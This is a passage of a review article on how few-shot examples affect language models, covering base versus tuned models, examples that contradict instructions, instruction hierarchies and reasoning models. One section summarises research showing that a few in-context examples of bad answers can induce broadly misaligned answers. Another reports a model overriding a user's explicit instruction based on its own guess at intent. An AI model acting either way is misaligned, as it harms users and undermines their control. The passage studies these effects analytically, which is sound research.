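| Llama 3 3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |

Without examples, the tuned models trailed by as much as 32.67 points, the gap for Llama 3 70B. With eight examples, they nearly caught up or moved ahead. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that tuned models depend more on particular prompting patterns than on their own reasoning ability.

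However, the researchers tested the two kinds of model differently. For the base models, they used a decoding method that starts each attempt with a different first token, which produces 20 distinct solutions. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, where attempts are nearly identical. This difference can greatly affect Pass@20 scores. If one attempt succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed 99.9% of the time, but at least one of 20 near-copies will succeed only about 30% of the time.

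The sampling method could explain why base models scored higher, but not why examples raised the tuned Llama 3 70B from 58% to 92%. Output format is a likely reason for that jump. The tuned models had to write their reasoning and answer inside a JSON object, while the base models could write freely and a small language model then extracted their first final answer. Eight worked examples may have helped the tuned models put a short, gradable answer in the right field. The JSON requirement may also have interfered with their reasoning.

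The scores without examples look more like a measurement problem than a lack of mathematical ability. The tuned version of Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, scored 17 points below the tuned Qwen3 with 0.6 billion, yet it scored 94% on Math-500, a set of much harder problems. Cheng and colleagues also found that recent tuned models did as well on GSM8K without examples as with them, once the script extracted the answer from the place the prompt specified. Munjal and colleagues don't report how many of the tuned models' answers were unusable, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

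On Math-500, the measured gap between the tuned and base Qwen3 models depended on the grading software. With one grader, the tuned Qwen3 14B scored 10.8 points below its base model, and with another it scored 0.8 points below. For Qwen3 8B, the gap went from 12.4 points to zero. Some of the disagreements between graders come from answers that write the same fraction with different LaTeX commands.

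The pattern on GSM8K also didn't carry over to MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations. With one example in the prompt, seven of the eight base models in the detailed results still beat their tuned versions. The example raised the base Kimi K2's score from 76% to 89% and the tuned version's from 70% to 75%. The base model gained more from the example in four of the eight pairs, and the tuned model gained more in the other four. So these results don't show that tuned models generally depend more on examples.

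### Scaling back the tuning

Another way to study what tuning does to few-shot performance is to undo part of it. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, used a method called partial adaptation, which needs no further training. It subtracts the base model's weights from the tuned model's weights and adds back only a fraction λ of the difference:

```
new weights = base weights + λ × (tuned weights − base weights)
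```

Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the tuned model. At λ = 5/8, a weight that is 0.40 in the base model and 0.48 in the tuned model becomes 0.45.

İrsoy and colleagues tried nine values of λ on 18 pairs of models with up to 141 billion parameters, using 21 datasets with 1 to 20 examples per prompt. The tuned model had the higher average score in nine pairs and the base model in the other nine. In all 18, the best result came from a λ below 1, and in 17 the best mixture beat both the base and tuned models. To measure any loss in the quality of open-ended answers, they used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. The last column gives the change in how often the judge preferred the model's answers, compared with the fully tuned version.

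| Model | Few-shot score, base | Few-shot score, tuned | Best mixture | Best λ | Change in AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 5/8 | −5.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 points |

Users can give up some of the few-shot gain to limit the drop in win rate. With a λ that lowers the win rate by at most 1% in relative terms, the few-shot score still rises over the tuned version by 5.9% for Llama 2 70B and 1.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

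The gains over the better of the two originals are small, at most 2.5 points, and slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best λ on the same datasets they used to report the score. The gains over the tuned version alone are larger, reaching 5.3 points for Mistral 7B v0.1.

İrsoy and colleagues start from the concern that tuning makes models wordy, which makes short answers hard to extract. This format problem could explain gains on datasets where the model writes an answer and a script extracts it. But on HellaSwag, PIQA and Winogrande, three tests of common sense, the model writes nothing, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to fixed answers. For both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, the best λ on these three tests was between 1/8 and 4/8, so wordiness can't fully explain the gains.

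The layout of the prompt might still have affected the scores. The published templates are plain text with headings such as "Question" and "Answer" and no chat markers, which suits a base model better than an assistant. The experiment also didn't test prompts without examples, so a mixture may have scored higher because it retained more knowledge from pretraining rather than because it used the examples better. Testing the same mixtures with and without examples, and with and without the chat template, would separate these explanations.

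## Examples as commands, and what happens when they contradict an instruction

A model that treats its examples as commands will keep following them even when an explicit instruction contradicts them. The flipped-label tests couldn't show this directly, because their examples contradicted what the model had learned in training. To test for it, researchers need a prompt whose examples contradict the instruction.

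### A run of scripted answers against one instruction

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, scripted conversations in which the assistant seems to have disobeyed the user from the start. The user's first message gives an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA", and then asks a factual question. The assistant replies "EU". The user asks another question without comment, and the assistant replies "EU" again. After 1 to 50 of these scripted replies, the model answers the next question itself. The examples are therefore in earlier assistant messages, where a chat model has most reason to follow them.

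The main experiment covered 13 post-trained models and 13 instructions. Five instructions asked for a fixed output, either one word or a short sentence, whatever the question was. The other eight asked for a full response. One of these asked for every question to be translated into Russian, while the scripted replies translated into French. Another asked for JavaScript, while the scripted replies used Python. For each pairing of model and instruction, the researchers ran 35 conversations at each of twelve lengths.

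The table shows how often each model followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths. The switch point is the number of scripted replies at which this rate first fell to 50% or lower.

| Model | Fixed output | Switch point | Full responses | Switch point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
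| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

Half of the twelve lengths have eight scripted replies or fewer, so evenly spaced lengths would have given lower averages. The weakest models stopped following the instruction with almost no pattern to copy. Qwen3 235B averaged about 1%, so even after a single contrary reply it can't have followed the fixed-output instructions much more than one time in seven.

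General ability doesn't explain the differences between models. With fixed outputs, neither a benchmark of hard science questions nor one of precise instruction following predicted which models would keep following the instruction. With full responses, the correlation with the instruction-following benchmark was 0.55, just short of statistical significance. Nobody has explained why the two Llama models do so well. Camassa and Shiller suggest that Meta trained them to respect system prompts, but the instruction in these conversations came in a user message.

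As scripted replies accumulate, the instruction also moves further back, so distance may account for part of the decline in long conversations. Repeating the instruction just before the last question would show how much. But distance can't explain why several models stopped following the instruction after one or two short replies.

### Instructions that agree with what the model would say anyway

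Some of the fixed outputs came in opposed pairs. In one conversation the user asks for "The earth is round" and the scripted replies are "The earth is flat", and in another the two are swapped. Camassa and Shiller did the same with "I love being helpful" and "I hate being helpful". Models followed the instruction to say the earth is round 33% of the time and the instruction to say it is flat 23% of the time. They followed the instruction to say "I love being helpful" 32% of the time and the instruction to say "I hate being helpful" 18% of the time. The Bayesian account predicts a gap in this direction, because the model's prior adds weight to the instruction in the first case of each pair and to the examples in the second.

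Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for more than half of the average gap. It followed instructions 87% of the time when they matched its priors and 6% of the time when they went against them, so its overall figure of 49% combines two very different rates. Five of the 13 models had a gap of one point or less, or a small gap in the opposite direction.

The effect is even weaker with full responses. When the user asked the model to express a liking or a dislike of being helpful in its answers, the average gap was only 4 points. Five models followed the request to express dislike more often than the request to express liking, Kimi K2 by 51 points. A few models do resist longer when an instruction fits their trained values, but these results don't support that as a general conclusion.

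Differences in the model's prior expectations help explain why tuned models often stuck to the usual meaning of a label in the flipped-label tests, yet can abandon an arbitrary instruction after two contrary replies. In the flipped-label tests, the examples had to overcome a strong expectation about the word "negative". A model has no comparable expectation that the answer to a trivia question should be "USA" rather than "EU", and only the instruction favors one over the other.

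### Why varied answers hold out longer

Eleven of the 13 models followed the instruction more often when it called for full responses rather than fixed outputs. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, the switch point moved from the first scripted reply to the 43rd. Full responses differ from fixed outputs in at least two ways, since the model has to read the question to produce them and they vary from one turn to the next.

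Camassa and Shiller separated these factors with two further kinds of instruction, which they tried on three models. The first told the model to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", while every scripted reply was "economics". The model had to read the question for this task, but its answers were only one word long. The second told the model to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about an animal, while the scripted replies were about geography, or the reverse. This task produced varied text without requiring the model to read the question.

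| What the instruction asked for | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same word every time | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| "Science" or "humanities" | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Sentences about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Sentences about an animal | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Full responses to the question (average) | 38% | 57% | 70% |

For Gemma and GPT-5.2, the classification task gave results close to those for a fixed word, and the unrelated sentences did at least as well as real responses. Varied output, rather than attention to the question, seems to protect these two models. This explanation does not fit Llama 3.3, which followed the instruction less often when the output varied. Its scores of 51% and 73% leave plenty of room for an effect, although Camassa and Shiller describe them as close to the ceiling.

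The varied answers were also longer, but length alone probably doesn't protect the instruction, because repeated four-word sentences such as "The earth is flat" overrode instructions about as easily as a repeated single word. Nobody has tried a long passage repeated word for word, or a different single word each time.

The benefit of variety suggests that the model is copying. On the Bayesian account, variety shouldn't matter much, because a French translation is about as strong evidence against "translate into Russian" as "EU" is against "answer USA", and both are strong. Variety should matter a good deal if the model is copying, because an induction head needs an earlier occurrence of the current token to promote what followed it. Camassa and Shiller also propose this explanation, but they base it only on the models' behavior and didn't examine their internals.

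### The effect of each training stage

The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B released its checkpoints, which let the researchers run the same conversations after each stage of post-training.

| Stage | Fixed output, average | After one scripted reply | Full responses, average | After one scripted reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4% | 43% | 4% | 30% |
| SFT and DPO | 11% | 85% | 22% | 94% |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 11% | about the same | 22% | about the same |

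DPO made a large difference when there was one scripted reply, but its advantage shrank quickly, and RLVR added no further improvement. With fixed outputs, all three checkpoints had fallen to zero by the 16th reply.

The SFT checkpoint's weakness may come from its data. In SFT conversations, each reply usually resembles the earlier ones, so the model is rarely trained to depart from them. DPO data also includes rejected responses, some of which presumably fail to follow an instruction. This is a guess, since Camassa and Shiller didn't vary the data. They also didn't test the base model, so we can't tell from their comparison whether post-training as a whole made OLMo more or less likely to follow a run of examples.

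### Inferring what the user meant, or copying

A model that answers in French after 43 French replies may have inferred that the user wants French, or it may just be repeating what came before. Its written reasoning offers some evidence about which explanation is right.

Turning reasoning on raised Hermes-4 70B from 2% to 68% with fixed outputs and from 4% to 60% with full responses. GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% with full responses. With fixed outputs, it rose to 64% from a starting point the paper gives as 10% in one place and 17% in another. Even with reasoning on, Hermes-4 dropped to 50% or lower after 31 scripted replies with fixed outputs and after 22 with full responses.

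Camassa and Shiller print three of Hermes-4's failures. In the first, the user had asked for Russian, but 43 earlier replies were in French. The model noticed the mismatch and, after going back and forth, inferred that the user had probably made a mistake in the instruction and that the examples showed their real intent, so it answered in French.

In another trace, from the conversation with "USA" and "EU" after eight scripted replies, the model identified the earlier answers as errors, wrote that every answer from now on should be "USA", and then output "EU". Copying explains that output much better than any theory about the user's wishes, since the model had just written down the correct answer.

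The remaining trace fits neither description. The user had asked for "I hate being helpful", but the scripted replies had all been "I love being helpful". Hermes-4 inferred from these replies that its programming probably prevented it from saying negative things, and it gave the positive answer again.

Three chosen traces can't show how common each kind of failure is, and what a model writes before answering may not be what causes the answer. In a more systematic second test, using the "USA" and "EU" conversations, the researchers told six models that the earlier answers were scripted, that the scripting would stop at some point, and that they should then take care to follow the instruction. This removes any reason to follow the pattern for a model that had been guessing at the user's intent, but it should have less effect on a model that copies.

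Gemma-3 12B rose from 14% to 54% and Gemma-3 27B from 8% to 35%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose only from 7% to 11%. Mistaken inference may therefore explain a fair part of the Gemma models' failures and little of Gemini's. But the explanation also repeated the instruction, which could have helped by itself. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute this to the small sample of 15 trials at each length, but a 48-point drop averaged over many lengths is too large for that and remains unexplained.

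The models' predictions are a poor guide to what they will do. When asked just before the last question whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern, they were right 83.5% of the time. But they followed the instruction in only 27% of these trials, so always predicting the pattern would have been right 73% of the time. Llama 3.3 predicted in 14% of trials that it would follow the instruction, but it did so in 93%. Asking for a prediction also changed how often models followed the instruction, from 41% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 10% to 33% for GPT-5.2.

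### When one sentence is enough

*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) tests the effect of a single sentence instead of fifty contrary replies. The sentence told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, and the test covered all 870 ordered pairs from a list of 30 words. In one example, the model is told to read "letter" as "mouse" and then has to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average, the redefinition raised the probability of the substitute word ("letter" in the example) from 0 to 59% and lowered that of the normal word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

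They then placed one sentence between the instruction and the text to complete, without saying that it had anything to do with the instruction. Its effect depended on how it used the words:

- After the instruction to read "letter" as "mouse", the sentence "The letter eats crumbs" changed almost nothing, since it uses "letter" as instructed.
- After the same instruction, "The mouse eats crumbs" made the model prefer "mouse" again.
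- After the opposite instruction, to read "mouse" as "letter", the sentence "The letter eats crumbs" reversed the model's preference from "mouse" to "letter".
- After that opposite instruction, "The mouse eats crumbs" weakened the preference for "mouse" without reversing it.

Without a redefinition, the same sentences had little effect. Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model treats an instruction as evidence that later text can revise. They found the same pattern with four other wordings of the instruction, tested on 56 pairs.

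A simpler explanation is hard to rule out. In both reversals, the word that became more likely was the one the added sentence had just used. Models tend to give more probability to recent words, and this tendency might be stronger when an instruction has left two words competing. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't separate this effect from a real change of interpretation. They also tested only one model, so the finding shows that a single sentence can reverse an instruction, but not how often that happens.

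One contrary example can also outweigh several that agree. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four small models examples of a rule they had to work out, such as which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for, and changed one example to follow a different rule. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by up to 58, and it still fell when there were seven correct examples alongside the bad one. When the change turned a right answer into a wrong one, 81% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers followed the bad example's rule.

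Jiao and colleagues also detected both rules in the models' middle layers, but the models came to favor one only in the late layers. Disabling a few of the relevant attention heads improved accuracy by more than 10%. If models process a conflict between instructions and examples in a similar way, it would be less surprising that Hermes-4 could write down the right answer and then output the wrong one. But Jiao and colleagues didn't test an instruction that opposed the examples, and Davidson and colleagues found that models use mostly different heads for instructions and examples.

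### Examples as evidence about who is speaking

Examples can also change a model's behavior on topics they don't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families examples of bad answers in one narrow area, then asked harmless questions about something else. With 16 examples, 1 to 24% of the answers were misaligned, meaning they went against how the developers want the model to behave. The effect appeared with as few as two examples. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and reasoning did not reliably prevent the effect.

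Camassa and Shiller describe this result in terms of a persona: the model infers from the examples what sort of character is answering, and continues as that character. A format cue or plain copying doesn't explain the result well, because the new questions have nothing in common with the old ones. A base model learns to infer the character in pretraining, since predicting a text well requires some idea of who wrote it. Post-training then makes the helpful assistant the overwhelming default.

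This is the Bayesian account with characters in place of tasks. Suppose the odds are 10,000 to 1 in favor of the helpful assistant, and a character who means harm is ten times as likely as the assistant to give a bad answer. Two bad answers bring the odds to 100 to 1, so the harmful character has a probability of about 1%. Four make the two characters equally likely, and 16 would make the harmful one almost certain.

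The measured rates rise far more slowly than that, reaching at most 24% after 16 examples. Each example may carry less weight, or the model may also assign some probability to a narrower possibility, an assistant that gives bad answers on one subject and is otherwise normal. More examples from that subject can't distinguish this assistant from a generally harmful one.

Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between the model's safety goals and its tendency to follow the context. They tested this by telling models to prioritize either safety, which reduced misaligned answers, or consistency with the context, which increased them. This explanation is compatible with the persona account, which covers why the change reaches unrelated questions. The conflict account adds an explanation of how strongly the model follows the context.

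The Hermes-4 trace in which the model concluded it couldn't say anything negative is a harmless case of the same inference. A persona may also partly explain why models resist a pattern when the answers vary. Camassa and Shiller suggest that natural-sounding replies keep a model closer to its assistant character than a column of "EU" answers does, though they didn't test this.

### What developers intend

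Developers mostly want models to follow the instruction when an example contradicts it. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority for text from different sources. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranks system messages first, followed by user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. Scripted assistant replies are part of the conversation history, so they rank below the user's instruction. Models of that period often failed to apply this order. When a lower-ranked source contradicted a higher one, GPT-4o's average score fell from 92% to 70%, and the best open model scored 48%.

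OpenAI sets out its own order of authority in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) puts the Spec's fixed rules first, then system messages, developer messages, user messages, and finally defaults that anyone can change. The model's own earlier messages, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority. When two messages at the same level conflict, the later one applies. An instruction also stops applying if it appears to be a mistake.

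Neither this ranking nor the accompanying rule on the letter and spirit of instructions mentions few-shot examples. Their status depends on where they appear in the prompt. Labeled reviews that a user types into a message are part of a user-level message, but they have no authority if the user puts them in quotation marks. They also have none if a developer enters them as earlier assistant messages, which the API allows, even though the developer wrote them to show what the answers should look like.

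Authority determines whose instructions a model should follow, but text without authority can still be evidence of what someone wants. OpenAI asks models to consider the context of an instruction as well as its wording. By that standard, a model should use earlier assistant messages to interpret an unclear instruction but shouldn't let them override a clear one.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old version and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. The current version adds several pages on context. Under this guidance, a model should use context to adapt its answers, but should not generalize too far from it or let it override the details of a request. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the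 model should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend.

Mowshowitz quotes passages in which OpenAI warns against two opposite errors. One is following instructions only literally, which fails in cases nobody foresaw, and the other is privately deciding what a person really wants, which takes the decision away from them. The Hermes-4 trace in which the model overruled the request for Russian would be an example of the second error if an OpenAI model had produced it. The Spec describes a goal, and Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI acknowledges its deployed models don't yet fully match it.

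Assigning an instruction to a higher role doesn't guarantee that a model will give it priority. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open models on conflicting instructions while changing only how each instruction reached the model. The first of two conflicting lines won 72 to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23 to 63% when they were in separate messages. In every Qwen model, an operator's policy placed at the start in the system message lost most conflicts with later lines. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose training included a ranking of roles, mostly followed the policy when they acted on either line.

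On tasks with tools and files, every model in every setting followed the same policy over a conflicting instruction less often when the policy was in the system message than when it was in a labeled user message. These conflicts were between two instructions, not an instruction and examples, but they show that an instruction's position can matter more than its rank. This puts any instruction that comes before a long run of examples at a disadvantage.

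### When the examples are the better guide

Following the examples is sometimes the right response. An instruction to "summarize each review briefly" doesn't specify a length, but three example summaries of five words each show what "briefly" means. Later text can also change what an earlier request calls for. Goworek and Dubossarsky give the example of someone who says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left. A listener who keeps boiling water is following the instruction but probably not doing what the speaker now wants.

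When examples contradict the instruction outright, which of them is more likely to be the mistake depends on who wrote the examples. Suppose users give the wrong instruction 1% of the time and get any one handwritten example wrong 5% of the time, independently. If one example contradicts the instruction, the example is five times as likely to be the error. If two examples do, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%, so the instruction is four times as likely to be the error. A model that switches to the pattern after two examples would then be correctly inferring what the user wants.

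Assistant messages deserve less trust, because an assistant that makes a mistake once tends to repeat it. If the first wrong reply has a probability of 5% and the rest follow automatically, 50 wrong replies are as likely as one, so the odds remain 5 to 1 in favor of the instruction however long the conversation gets.

The user's reaction is evidence too. In the conversations that Camassa and Shiller wrote, the user keeps asking questions and never objects. If a user who wanted Russian would let a French reply pass half the time, the chance of three passing without complaint is one in eight. That changes the odds from 5 to 1 in favor of the instruction to 8 to 5 against it. A person reading the transcript might well accept Hermes-4's interpretation that the user had come to want French, so the scores count some defensible readings as failures. Real users would usually complain or repeat the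 instruction long before the 43rd reply.

When the evidence is this balanced, the model can also point out the conflict. OpenAI asks its models to make a safe guess and state their assumptions, or to ask a question where appropriate, and to seek confirmation before any action with serious consequences that might rest on a user's mistake. A model could follow this guidance by translating into Russian and noting that the earlier translations were in French. Models rarely do this. In the tests by Laddha and colleagues, at most 3% of the replies that chose between two conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged, based on a search for typical phrases.

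Researchers could test whether a model infers the user's intent or copies the examples by presenting the same contradictory examples both as the user's own work in a single message and as earlier assistant messages. A model that infers intent should follow them more often when the user wrote them. A model that copies should follow them about equally in both cases, or more often as assistant messages, because those look most like the reply it is about to write.

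## Examples as limits on the answers and methods a model tries

Examples can narrow what a model tries even when nothing else in the prompt conflicts with them. For instance, three labeled movie reviews can keep a model from answering "mixed" if none of them has that label. Accuracy doesn't reliably measure this narrowing. It rises if the model drops three of its four ways of solving a problem and keeps the most reliable one, and it falls if a long prompt confuses the model, even though the model still tries everything it tried before.

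### Counting answers and methods

Suppose a model has to name a whole number from 2 to 100 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. Eight numbers qualify, from 13 and 25 up to 97. The model could test numbers one by one, list the candidates for each divisor and look for overlaps, add 1 to a multiple of 12, or set up equations. An experimenter samples 100 solutions with each of three prompts and counts the differences among the valid ones. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

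| Prompt | Valid solutions | Distinct valid answers | Distinct methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 80 | 8 | 4 |
| Three examples that all list candidates | 90 | 3 | 1 |
| Three examples from an unrelated task | 40 | 7 | 4 |

The listing examples limit the model, though they raise its accuracy. The unrelated examples halve its accuracy and narrow its answers very little.

Even the drop from eight answers to seven may not be real, because a smaller set of valid solutions will contain fewer rare ones by chance. If only two of the 80 valid solutions in the first row used equations, a random sample of 40 would include neither about 25% of the time (40/80 × 39/79). A fair comparison requires drawing the same number of valid solutions from each condition before counting.

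The experimenter also needs a rule for when two outputs count as different. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tests how varied models' answers are. It counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot but new character names does not count as different. A classifier trained to apply this rule agreed with human judgments on 79% of 100 new pairs. To count the methods a model tries, an experimenter would need a similar rule for when two solutions use different methods.

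### Reasoning models that lose accuracy

The best-known warning about examples is in *DeepSeek-R1*, where Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" their reasoning model's performance, but give no figures for the loss.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested five other models, three from the Qwen3 family and two distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on R1's written solutions). They used AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, which consists of hard science questions. For each question, the researchers retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 and put them in the prompt with full worked solutions by R1. All five models did worse with examples on both tests. On AIME, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16% with one example and by up to 35% with three. On GPQA, it fell by 1 to 5% with one and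 4 to 8% with three. AIME has only 30 problems, so the smallest drop there amounts to about two problems, but every model's accuracy fell.

Examples can also cause errors on easy tasks. In *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026), models read the commentary on a penalty shootout with altered rules, such as a point for every miss, and named the winner. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1, made no mistakes in 700 attempts without examples. With three solved questions under the same rules in the prompt, it made 55 mistakes in 700 attempts. The questions in the test with examples came from the half that were hardest for the 14 models, which biases the comparison for most of them. This is unlikely to explain R1's mistakes, since it made none without examples.

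*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most evidence about the cause. It appeared in August 2026 but uses models from 2024, none of them a reasoning model like R1. Mathstral-7B is tuned for mathematics, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are general assistants. All three answered GSM8K school math problems with either no examples or 1 to 16 randomly chosen examples. Some prompts used the dataset's human-written solutions, and others used the model's own solutions to problems from the same training set, provided the final answer was right.

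Answer format could easily have distorted the results. With one dataset example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a script looked for the dataset's answer marker, but the same solutions scored 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked the model to state its final number. The table's few-shot results use the follow-up prompt. The ranges cover the different numbers of examples and, for dataset examples, prompts with and without an instruction about answer format.

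| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| No examples, plus "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Dataset examples | 72.0–74.2% | 81.3–87.6% | 78.0–80.3% |
| The model's own examples | 81.6–83.6% | 89.4–89.6% | 72.8–77.7% |
| The model's own examples, written after "Let's think step by step" | 84.8–85.5% | 91.1–91.6% | 81.1–84.4% |

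Mathstral lost about 10 points or more with dataset examples and at most 2.2 points with its own examples. Qwen lost between 1 and 7 points with dataset examples and gained about one point with its own. Pushkin and colleagues write that Qwen reached no more than 83.4% with dataset examples, but their detailed results go up to 87.6%, so Qwen's loss can be much smaller than they suggest.

Llama gained 11 to 13 points from the dataset examples, though "Let's think step by step" helped at least as much. Without the examples or that prompt, Llama sometimes gave an answer first and then a justification. On a problem about mixing drinks, it began with "16 liters", worked out the correct figure of 15, and then returned to 16. Examples that put the reasoning first may have helped only by correcting this order.

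The models always output the most probable next token, so each prompt produced a single solution. These changes in accuracy can't show whether Mathstral had fewer methods available with the examples in its prompt.

### Four explanations for the loss

At least four explanations are plausible, and each implies a different remedy:

- The examples impose a method that doesn't suit the new problem. Examples with a suitable method should then be harmless.
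- They impose a style of writing unlike the model's own. Examples in the model's own style should then be harmless.
- They distract the model with irrelevant content. Rewriting them in the model's own style should then make little difference.
- Reinforcement learning used questions without examples, so the few-shot prompt is unfamiliar. Training on few-shot prompts should then remove the loss.

Mathstral's results count against distraction as the main cause on GSM8K, because its own examples did little harm even though they were about other problems, just as the dataset's were. Style is a better explanation, and Qwen's results also support it. When the prompt told Qwen to use the dataset's answer format, it did so almost every time, and its accuracy was lower than with the same number of examples and no such instruction. But the source of the examples changes more than style. GSM8K's human-written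 solutions are short, and a model that imitates them may also skip steps it would normally write out, so Pushkin and colleagues can't separate the effect of an imposed style from that of an imposed method.

Wang and colleagues propose two causes for the losses of the two distilled models in *From Harm to Help*: a model copies steps from a problem that looks similar, and it fails to carry over the strategy that would have helped. An unfamiliar style can't explain these losses, because the models had learned to reason from R1's solutions and the examples were in a style they already used.

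One of Wang and colleagues' two illustrations is weaker than they suggest. The example problem involved splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18. The new problem used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. Wang and colleagues treat this as a misapplied shortcut, but if the number uses each digit once, the conclusion is correct, even if the model copied the idea from the example. A multiple of 22 is also a multiple of 11, so the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11. Because the digits total 36, the difference must also be even, and it can't exceed 16, so it has to be zero.

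The other case better illustrates a limit. The example problem prohibited certain neighboring pairs. The new problem was to choose chairs from a row of 16 so that no chosen chair had chosen chairs on both sides, which allows two in a row but not three. The model prohibited choosing any two neighboring chairs, as in the example, and so excluded valid arrangements. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

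Wang and colleagues also tried removing the example before the model wrote its final answer. The model reasoned with the example in view, then answered using only the question and that reasoning. It was more accurate than with ordinary one-example prompts but less accurate than without examples. So some of the harm occurs when the model writes its answer, and some probably occurs earlier, in the reasoning.

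A longer procedure turned the loss into a gain. The model compared the two problems, noted which strategies carried over, and then solved the new problem without seeing the worked solution. This raised GPT-4.1 from 34% to 48% on AIME. With an added round of self-correction, the smaller distilled model gained 12 points over answering directly. The extra steps give a model more chances to get the answer right, but the procedure also beat other methods that use extra computation. The examples evidently contained useful information that the models did not get from an ordinary few-shot prompt.

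No experiment here directly tests the mismatch with reinforcement learning. The distilled models learned from R1's solutions and had no reinforcement learning of their own, so it can't be necessary for the loss. A mismatch with fine-tuning in general could still explain the loss, since these models may also have been fine-tuned on very few prompts with worked examples. Adding such prompts to one of two otherwise identical training runs would test this.

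### When examples help, and what developers advise

R1 itself can benefit from examples. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.8% without examples to 91.3% with 30. The line between adjacent levels is a convention, so a model can't work out by reasoning alone where it falls in a particular dataset, but labeled reviews can show it. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) argues that in-context learning improves the performance of reasoning models in general and reduces overthinking.

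Examples may also clarify an unfamiliar question. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 28 older models about inferences that allow exceptions, such as whether it is reasonable to infer that Tweety flies from "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird." Examples raised Claude 3 Haiku's score from 51%, about chance, to 76%, but lowered Claude 3 Opus's from 97% to 90%. Models that already scored above 90% had little room to improve, which explains part of this contrast but not why Opus got worse.

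DeepSeek advises R1's users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format, without giving examples. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's guide to its o-series reasoning models recommends avoiding chain-of-thought prompts. This advice is narrower than DeepSeek's, because a prompt can include labeled examples without worked reasoning. Both recommendations date from 2025 or earlier, so neither is good evidence about the models of late 2026.

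DeepSeek's blanket advice against examples also doesn't fit R1's results on reviews. A more defensible rule is to leave out worked solutions to problems the model can already solve, and to keep examples that convey a convention or a personal preference. Anyone who depends on the results should test the model with and without examples.

### Contextual entrainment

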